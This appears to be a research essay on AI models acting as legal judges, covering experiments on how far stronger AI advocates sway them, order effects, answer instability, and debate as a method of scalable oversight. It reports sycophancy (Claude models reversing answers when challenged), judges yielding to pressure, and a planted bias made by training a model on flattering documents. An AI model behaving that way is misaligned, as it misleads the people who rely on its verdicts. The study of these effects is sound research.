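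GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that a party's argument can affect its decisions. In South Dakota, the party arguing for the law of the place of the accident cited *Peters v. Peters*, a Hawaii case that gave its position little support. Six of GPT-4o's 21 wrong decisions mentioned that case, while none of the 17 judges who reached the same wrong answer did. The model may have relied too heavily on a weak argument from a memorandum, or it may have chosen its answer first and then cited the case to justify it.

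Two models with perfect scores can also differ in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose both always choose the right law when the memoranda are evenly matched, but when the wrong side has a much better lawyer, one is still always right and the other is right only 70% of the time. Both would score 100% in Posner and Saran's experiment.

A model that always ignores a party's occupation could still be easily swayed by a skilled lawyer, because judges are supposed to disregard such facts but listen to legal argument. A model that cares only about legal reasons might even be more vulnerable to a bad argument that sounds legal. The perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are evidence that they resist irrelevant facts, but not that they resist better advocacy. Testing the latter requires an experiment that keeps the facts the same and changes the quality of the arguments.

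## AI judges hearing stronger and weaker advocates

Suttle and Lillis tested 20 AI judge set-ups and counted how often the stronger of two AI advocates won.

### Fifteen split appeals

To find hard cases, the researchers chose 15 in which at least one appeal judge had dissented. Five came from U.S. federal appeal courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. The U.S. cases were part of a set of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had built for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument, with the names changed.

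The four advocate models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis chose them because early tests suggested that some were more persuasive than others. For every case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model saw only the facts and the central legal question. In the other, it also saw a summary of what the lawyers had argued in the real case. This produced 300 arguments per model and 1,200 in total.

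For each trial, Suttle and Lillis picked a case at random and drew one argument for each side, from two different advocates. They gave the same prompts to all 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model given different amounts of time to reason. This produced about 24,000 trials, or 1,200 for each set-up.

Because sides are assigned at random, GPT-5.1 should get the better side of a case about as often as GPT-4o does. If GPT-5.1 wins much more often, the difference must come from what it wrote.

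### Pairwise persuadability

Suttle and Lillis measure how strongly a judge model favours one of two advocates with the formula

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p₂ is 50 divided by 200, or 0.25. The stronger advocate won 25 percentage points more often than the 50% that an unmoved judge would have given it. The highest possible score is 0.5.

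Four advocates make six pairs. Suttle and Lillis call the average over all six pairs population persuadability. They calculate it by adding up the differences in wins between the two advocates in each pair and dividing by twice the total number of trials. Suppose the stronger advocate wins 75, 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50 of 100 trials in the six pairs. The differences are 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, which add up to 150. Dividing by 1,200 gives 0.125, so the stronger advocate wins 62.5% of the time on average, 12.5 percentage points above half.

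A score depends on the advocates as well as the judge, since any judge would seem impossible to persuade if all four advocates were equally good. Chance also raises scores, because the formula counts a lead for either advocate as persuasion. A judge who decided by coin toss, with 100 trials for each pair, would score about 0.04 rather than zero. The lowest scores in the experiment, around 0.08, therefore indicate less persuasion than they appear to, although Suttle and Lillis found every score statistically significant.

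### How often the stronger advocate won

The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge model. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to about 90%. The table shows some results from trials in which the advocates had not seen the original arguments.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins, all pairs | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pair |
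|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (large) | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 (large) | 61% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (large) | 61% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning (large) | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (small) | 70% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (small) | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning (small) | 59% | 63% |

Each figure for the most unequal pair comes from only about 116 trials, so it is uncertain by about 8 percentage points. The results from the 20 set-ups also aren't independent, because all the set-ups used the same prompts. If GPT-5.1 was assigned the better side too often by chance, its win rate would be too high with every judge model. But such luck could hardly produce a win rate of 73%, let alone 90%.

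A company's larger model was usually less persuadable than its smaller one. More time to reason lowered the scores of the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in five of six comparisons, but the differences were small.

The judge models all date from 2025. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so Suttle and Lillis used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. Researchers have since tested newer models for the effect of argument order and for resistance to pressure, but those tests did not set a strong lawyer against a weak one. Suttle (2026) adds in *Judge Dread?* that other kinds of case or different instructions to the models might have changed the results.

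### Independent or confused

GPT-5 nano had the lowest score, which could mean that it was the most independent judge in the experiment or that it couldn't tell good arguments from bad. Suttle and Lillis used three checks to distinguish between these explanations.

They first examined each case separately. A model with its own view of a case should tend to favour the same party whoever argues for it. Each model judged each case about 40 times per condition, so a preference was statistically significant if the model chose the same party in at least roughly 27 of those trials.

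They then repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The order has no legal significance, so a model that decides on the merits should give the same answer both times.

Finally, they asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then showed it one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to the model's earlier answer. A model that understands the case should be harder to persuade than one that agrees with whatever it reads.

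| Judge model | Cases with a stable preference | Results changed by reversing the order | Answers changed by a one-sided argument | Same, as a reply to the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 80% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 67% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 22% | 44% | 75% |
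| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 53% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano does badly on all three. Reversing the order changed 58% of its results, about what chance would produce, and a single argument for the other side usually changed its decision. Its low score probably means that two opposing arguments cancelled each other out. The large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had scores similar to some of the small ones, but they seem to have got them by reaching a decision and sticking to it.

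Stable preferences alone are weak evidence that a model has a settled view. Suttle and Lillis describe the order of the arguments as random, but also say that the party who won the real case was always the first party. If the winner always came first, a model that chose whichever argument came second would appear to have a settled view. Magistral Small, another small model, had a significant preference in eight of the 15 cases and favoured the second party in all eight. It also leaned toward the second party in the reversal test, so position probably explains many of its apparent views.

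### Order and chance

Reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of results across the 20 set-ups. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model can answer differently when asked the same question again, as GPT-4o sometimes did in the war-crimes appeal.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used their 500 split decisions to measure how often a model gives conflicting answers to the same question. They asked three models from 2024 each question twenty times, with identical text and settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, though they could not turn down its randomness, and it gave conflicting answers on 28% of them.

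A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed, so GPT-4o's 43% instability rate overstates how often it would reverse itself. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three. A legal expert who read some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the same considerations differently. This is somewhat reassuring about the quality of the reasoning, but a party could still lose by chance when another run would have gone in their favor.

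Models are steadier on questions with a clear answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer five times out of five on 97% of the questions in an official law school admission test, and Claude Opus 4 on 95%. (Five attempts also leave less room for disagreement than twenty.)

To allow for this instability, Suttle and Lillis recorded how often each judge model gave its usual answer to a case when given no arguments. They conclude that in almost all set-ups, reversing the order changed results by more than instability could explain. Their conclusion is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two runs of such a model would differ in about 3% to 6% of cases, depending on how its unusual answers were spread among them, and reversing the order changed the result in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the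 time, so two runs would differ in 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed its result in 11%, which is within that range, so the conclusion is not convincing for this model, and the order may not have affected it at all.

The reversal test used the advocates who differed most, so order may matter more between evenly matched ones. Reversing the order changed only 16% of DeepSeek V3.1's legal decisions, or 24% in its reasoning version. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries changed 53% of DeepSeek V3.1's verdicts on which was better. The same swap changed 24% of the verdicts from GPT-OSS-120b, the least affected of the four models in that test.

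Some newer models are still swayed by the order in which they see the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judge models compared a research proposal with a version containing a planted flaw, and often picked the sound one in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, even though its stated reasons usually identified the flaw when it chose correctly. Yet in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4 showed no order effect. A Gemma model in the same experiment was right 95% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 29% of the time when it came second. The effect of order evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so a test on summaries or research proposals is a poor guide to how order would affect a model judging between two lawyers.

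### Hearing one side or both

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7% of its answers after reading an argument for the other side, which is no more than its ordinary variation. The most persuasive advocate in the experiment, arguing unopposed on questions that had divided appeal judges, had no visible effect. This raises the concern that the model, rather than being too easily swayed, settles on an answer before considering the arguments.

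The Claude models changed their answers much more often when the argument came as a reply to their own answer: the share rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 29% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Suttle and Lillis had expected models to stick to an answer they had already given, as GPT-5.1 tended to. They attribute the Claude models' behavior to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A hearing with two advocates largely removes this problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

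Some newer models also change their verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, asked nine models to classify material, for example as safe or harmful, and then disputed their answers. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to it, such as swapping the order of two arguments, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections, such as a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71% over ten turns. Objections that another AI model adapted to the replies changed 62% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least affected by repetition and trivial changes, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The researchers chose material on which the models were likely to be unsure, and none of it was a legal dispute, so the percentages should not be applied to courts. They do show that a model can give consistent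 verdicts when unchallenged and still be easily persuaded to change them.

A single emotional plea has less effect. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5, 9% became milder and 9% harsher, a split that random variation alone could produce. With Claude Opus 4.6, 8% became milder and 14% harsher, so the statement hurt defendants more often than it helped. The average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models.

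The one-sided results make the two-sided ones more surprising. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 85 of 116 trials. Suppose GPT-5.1 argued for the party Claude already favoured in half of the trials and won all of those. It must then have won 27 of the other 58, or 47%, while arguing against Claude's leaning. But when GPT-5.1 argued against that leaning with no opponent, it changed only 11% of Claude's answers. Even if GPT-5.1 had by chance argued for the favoured party in 60% of the trials, and won them all, it would still have won a third of the rest.

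Claude therefore seems to have kept to its view more often when nobody argued for it than when GPT-4o argued for it badly. Perhaps a model works out a side's case for itself when that side is silent, but relies on the advocate's version when there is one. If so, a tenant might do worse with a poor AI advocate than with none, as she might before a human judge who leaves the questions to her lawyer. Suttle and Lillis did not test this, but they could by removing GPT-4o's arguments from the same trials and seeing whether GPT-5.1 won less often.

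### Substance and form

GPT-5.1 may have won by making points that GPT-4o missed, or just by making the same points better. Persuading a judge with points the other side missed is easier to defend.

Suttle and Lillis expected that if substance was what counted, giving advocates the original lawyers' arguments would help weak advocates more than strong ones, because a weak advocate that had missed the best point would now have it. The gap between weak and strong advocates shrank in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount.

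Suttle and Lillis also made two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the original arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight pairings of an advocate with one of the four judge models. GPT-4o's informed copy won about 61% of its trials overall, and GPT-5.1's about 54%. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. That overstates the evidence, because the four judges apparently read the same pairs of arguments, so one batch of good arguments could have swayed all four. Still, GPT-4o's larger gain is what one would expect if substance mattered.

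Substance may have a larger effect than this small gain suggests, because the advocates could have found most of the original arguments on their own. A good summary of the facts can make the main points fairly obvious. A stronger test would remove an important point from one side's argument and keep the style the same.

Language models probably know more American law than Irish law, so if they respond to legal content, they should be better at picking out the stronger argument in American cases. Most of them did favour the stronger advocate more in those cases. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the judge and the advocates had seen the original arguments, the stronger advocate won 80% of the American trials and 56% of the Irish ones. Within a single country, each pair of advocates met only about 30 times, and a judge who tossed a coin would score about 0.07. Several models scored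 no higher than that on the Irish cases. But there were only five cases from each country, so the cases themselves could have caused the difference, and the variation between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

If the judge models were responding to good legal argument, they should tend to agree with lawyers about which arguments are good. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and asked which was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. One graduate put Gemini 3 Pro well below the rest.

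The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. Their ratings are therefore too unreliable to show that the judge models were wrong about GPT-4o, but they suggest that the models were responding to something not obvious to a trained reader.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether the number and type of arguments were associated with winning. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. The type of argument had a more consistent association, with arguments that relied mainly on text winning more often than those that relied mainly on purpose. In the boiler dispute, for example, the tenant's lawyer could argue from the lease's wording that a text message is written, or from its purpose that the clause exists to make sure the landlord knows about the fault. Text was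 the most important basis for 35% of GPT-5.1's arguments, compared with 14% of GPT-4o's.

This might explain part of GPT-5.1's advantage. However, an advocate may argue from purpose because the wording is against it. In that case, the weak position caused both the choice of argument and the defeat. The counts of precedents in Supreme Court briefs had the same problem.

### Arguments that fit the model's beliefs

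The three checks can show that a judge model has its own view, but not that the view is good. A prejudiced model would also have stable preferences, ignore the order of the arguments and resist a one-sided plea. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion.

Zahraei and colleagues had 15 models score arguments for persuasiveness from one to seven. One model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, but gave the same sentence a 6 when "can" was changed to "cannot". Neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. Averaged over many harmful or false claims, the gap between a claim and its negation was up to 3.4 points. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the gap. In 88% of the failures the researchers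 analysed, the model described the argument as lacking evidence but still gave it a high score.

Preferring true statements isn't a flaw in a judge, so to separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. The model's score for the claim that he is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its scores for some well-written attacks on him fell from 7 to 1. Training another copy on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between one and two points. Because Anvik doesn't exist, the training must have caused the shifts, not facts about him. A company could gain an advantage in the same way by training a judge model on flattering documents about itself, and an ordinary test of the model's abilities might not reveal the bias.

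Prior beliefs are a particular problem for an adjudicator who must decide on the record. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models an authoritative document supporting a claim the models had learned to reject. When the claim was false, Gemma 2 9B overrode the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o mini 39% and OLMo 3 7B 19%. Lee, Hwang and colleagues similarly found in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) that models marking answers against a supplied reference became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. The equivalent in court would be a model rejecting an undisputed fact in the file because it is unusual.

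Zahraei and colleagues found the same bias when they had models judge debates in which both speeches had the same structure. GPT-4o mini scored the speaker on the true side about two points higher, and OLMo 3 7B about a third of a point higher. Most of the models they name are small or old, so larger and newer ones may do better.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that a judge model tended to rate arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the debating models' own prior beliefs. The judge didn't necessarily share those beliefs, so the result does not contradict Zahraei and colleagues. But it means that an advocate model may argue one side more skillfully than the other. Randomly assigning sides evens out this difference over many trials, but not in a single case.

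## Whether persuasion leads judges to the right answer

GPT-5.1 won far more trials than GPT-4o before the same judge models, but the experiment could not show whether those models decided better or worse as a result, because split appeals have no agreed answers. Suppose a tenant's case depends on whether a text message counts as writing, and a judge model rules for her only when her advocate is strong. The strong advocate prevented a mistake if lawyers agree that a text message counts, and caused one if they agree that it does not. When lawyers disagree, the result shows only that the model can be persuaded.

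AI safety researchers have studied persuasion using questions with known answers to learn whether people, or weaker AI models, could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would usually win.

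Experiments on this idea measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. In a debate, one advocate argues for the right answer and another for a wrong one. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, whom researchers usually assign to the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the advocate would be 50% accurate.

### Two advocates or one

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them experienced student debaters, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The advocates could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection, with language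 models as the advocates and both people and models as judges.

| Experiment | Advocates | Judges | Accuracy with no advocate | With one advocate | With two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | Human | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Human | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

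A second advocate helped in three of the four comparisons. The exception is probably due to GPT-4 being a poor liar. When GPT-4 was the only advocate, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. When a human was the only advocate and argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debates with consultancies is not perfectly controlled, because they added the consultancies several months after the debates began. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. Comparing debate with no advocate at all is a harder test, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment debate raised accuracy over that baseline by 28 percentage points for both human and AI judges. But those judges had not read the story, so almost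 any genuine information about it would have helped.

### More persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive advocates. They had a model write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most convincing. They created 20 advocates of different strengths by varying the number of versions and the underlying model, and sometimes by having a model criticise and revise a draft. They then rated the advocates in a tournament.

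The advocates were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger advocates. When two copies of the same advocate debated each other, the judge was more accurate when that advocate was stronger. But in consultancy, where one advocate argues without an opponent, more persuasive advocates made the judge less accurate.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from evidence. The stronger advocates used more genuine quotations, which the judge could trust. In a separate test, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because it let the advocate for the wrong answer explain the evidence away. Verified quotations may also help explain why debate worked better here than opposing experts did with mock jurors. Hearing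 opposing experts made the jurors more sceptical but no better at recognising flawed research.

The advocates' replies to each other seem to matter less than hearing from both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two opposing advocates who had not seen each other's arguments. Training the models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy.

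### When the judge can see the evidence

A judge in court has the record, so experiments that hide the story from the judge may exaggerate how much argument would help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges on nine tasks. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. It also helped most judges do better than they did alone when the article was hidden, but had mixed results when nothing was hidden. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate.

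Kenton and colleagues found that in tasks based on an article, judges did better when given the article than after any debate about it. The correct side was easier to argue, but stronger advocates improved accuracy only modestly. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges tended to believe them whether or not they had chosen correctly. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

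Results with newer models are also mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agree or disagree with it. They scored a weaker judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic responded. Further replies after the first critique added almost no benefit.

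Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a judge should check an advocate's statements against the record. The critics were also free to agree with the proposed solution, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. The smallest judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judge model did about 6% better when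 two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

### Human judges with prior beliefs

People are more likely to have strong views about COVID-19 than about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about the disease that scientific papers had settled but the public still disputed. Half of the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim in a debate, or only one side in a consultancy. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy.

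In the consultancies, the truth was easier to argue, but a single unopposed advocate could still talk judges out of the right answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one, compared with 51% for judges who began with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which were right in 70% of debates, like the human judges, or 78.5% when told to take on the background and beliefs of a particular person.

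In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the human judges improved from 41% to 58% after a debate, while those who heard a consultant went from 51% to 49%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, the final gap of 9 points could also easily be chance.

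### Legal questions with known answers

A few studies have tested debate on legal tasks with an agreed answer. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) used contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Two AI advocates argued for two rounds, with or without an AI judge to decide at the end. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups, each of which used a single model for every role.

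This result shows that a judge does better than the advocates, but not that hearing from them helps a judge do better than working alone. An extra model might also help just by providing another opinion. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on questions about statutes, cites evidence that voting may explain much of the improvement that researchers attribute to debate.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared using a judge with other ways of settling a debate among several models. The judge raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions, but the benefit was smaller on legal tasks and with stronger models. These results don't show what happens when one side of a legal question has the better advocate.

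### When the weaker advocate is right

Debate experiments usually give both sides the same model, so neither has the better advocate. Michael and colleagues note that a standard criticism of adversarial trials is that advocates differ in skill, and suggest that AI debates can avoid this problem by using identical models. Parties who choose their own lawyers, or their own AI advocates, won't be so evenly matched.

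Suppose the tenant says she reported the broken boiler on 3 March, before she stopped paying rent, and the landlord says she first mentioned it in April. She is right, but the record is unclear. With equally good lawyers, she would win 70% of such hearings, because the truth is easier to argue. Now suppose the landlord has a much better lawyer, who would beat hers 75% of the time if the truth favoured neither side. The two advantages can be combined as

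ln(p / (1 − p)) = t + s

where p is the chance that the correct side wins, t is the advantage of being right and s is its advocate's lead in skill, both in log-odds. Khan and colleagues' ratings combine in much the same way, although in their data t grew with the advocates' skill. Here t is 0.85 and s is −1.10, so the tenant wins only 44% of the time. If she had the better lawyer instead, she would win 88%. If chance decided which side got the better lawyer, the judge would be right 66% of the time on average, compared with 70% when the lawyers were equal.

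Making the judge less persuadable might help the tenant only slightly. A judge half as sensitive to both the truth and the lawyers' skill would find for her 47% of the time, compared with the original judge's 44%. A judge half as sensitive to skill but equally sensitive to the truth would find for her 57% of the time. Accuracy in such a case depends on how sensitive the judge is to the truth relative to the lawyers' skill.

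Some evidence suggests that weak advocates lose cases they should win. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates their judges got wrong, the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the advocate chose poor quotations. In both studies, the researchers identified these failures by reading the debates afterwards, when they already knew which side was right.

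*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its experiment, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose a culprit. One AI advocate accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, and did this equally often for each side.

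Rewriting one side's arguments moved decisions toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. People were about twice that, or 17 points, more likely to choose a suspect when the accuser had the rewritten arguments than when the opponent did. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so the experiment changed more than wording.

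Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. Rhetoric that wasn't selected this way would probably have a smaller effect, although a real advocate could also test arguments on AI judges and keep what worked. All the debates came from four stories, so the results might differ with others.

Arguing for the truth gave advocates little advantage in these debates. People were right roughly half of the time overall, 63% when the advocate for the truth spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because it was fixed within each story and two of the stories may have been harder. If being right hardly helps, even a small difference in skill can decide the result. People who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those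 who gave other reasons, so the evidence may have been more useful than many people realised.

Courts rarely find out later whether they were right, so they can't easily measure how much the truth helps a party (t). Two good advocates might help a judge find out whether a tenant reported a fault on 3 March, which has a right answer. But some questions may not have one, such as whether a text message counts as writing. Hearing both sides could still improve the judge's reasons, but if both readings are equally defensible, t is zero and the lawyers' relative skill may decide the case.

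## Human and AI results on one scale

In Travis County, a lawyer at the 90th percentile had a dismissal rate 6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 73% of trials. A simple model can put both results on one scale, but it also shows that the comparison can prove little.

### Merits plus advocacy

When the tenant and landlord disagreed about the date she reported the broken boiler, her chance of winning depended on the advantage of being right plus her lawyer's lead in skill. The same sum can include a term for the judge:

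ln(p / (1 − p)) = m + kd

Here p is the chance that side A wins, m is how far the merits favour A in this judge's view, and d is how much better A's advocate is than B's. The persuadability coefficient, k, is the weight the judge gives to that difference. If k is zero, the difference has no effect on p. Both m and kd are in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.

Economists use a very similar formula, called a litigation success function, to study how much people spend on lawsuits. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed one that Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, write in this form:

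p = Fxᵅ / (Fxᵅ + (1 − F)yᵅ)

F is the defendant's fault on a scale from 0 to 1, x and y are the plaintiff's and defendant's efforts, and α is how decisive effort is. In log-odds, this becomes ln(F / (1 − F)) + α ln(x / y). The first term represents the merits, α corresponds to k, and ln(x / y) corresponds to d.

Suppose the tenant sues the landlord for leaving her without heat, and F is 0.7. If both sides make the same effort, she wins 70% of the time. If the landlord makes twice the effort and α is 1, her chance falls to 54%. If α is 0.5, it falls only to 62%. Hirshleifer and Osborne count a result as just when the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and conclude that whether this happens depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

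Adding the terms also has a basis in probability theory. Under Bayes' rule, a court multiplies its prior odds of guilt by a number for the strength of the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives success functions this way. The court in their model takes the evidence at face value and does not consider how much each side spent on producing it.

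*Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages* (De Mot and Miceli, 2014) derives Hirshleifer and Osborne's function, with α equal to 1, by assuming that the parties do not know which way the court leans. Each court in the model would always decide the same evidence the same way, and the probability comes from the parties not knowing which court they will get. Similarly, the coefficient k describes a judge's decisions over many cases better than it predicts any one of them.

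Osório and Luppi object that in such formulas enough effort can win any case. In their alternative, the strength of each side's arguments caps its chance of winning. A plaintiff whose arguments have a strength of 0.6 can never win more than 60% of the time, however much effort she puts in. If they are right, the log-odds model is reasonable for ordinary differences between lawyers but will exaggerate the effect of very large ones.

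### The same judge on easy and hard cases

Win rates depend on the cases as well as the judge. They would vary with the cases even if the better advocate's advantage were always worth 1 in log-odds to a given judge and that advocate argued each side equally often.

| Merits favour one side by | Better advocate wins when on the favoured side | Better advocate wins when on the other side | Average | Pairwise persuadability |
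|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 0.02 |

The same judge appears in every row, but looks twice as persuadable when a case is evenly balanced as when the merits favour one side by 2. A researcher who tested one judge on split appeals and another on routine evictions could easily mistake a difference between the cases for a difference between the judges.

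Converting a win rate to log-odds only partly solves the problem if the rate averages unlike cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 73% converts to 1.0, which would be the correct kd if every case were evenly balanced. But Claude had a stable preference for one party in 87% of the cases. If the merits had favoured one side by 2 log-odds in every case, kd would have to be about 1.9 to produce the same 73%.

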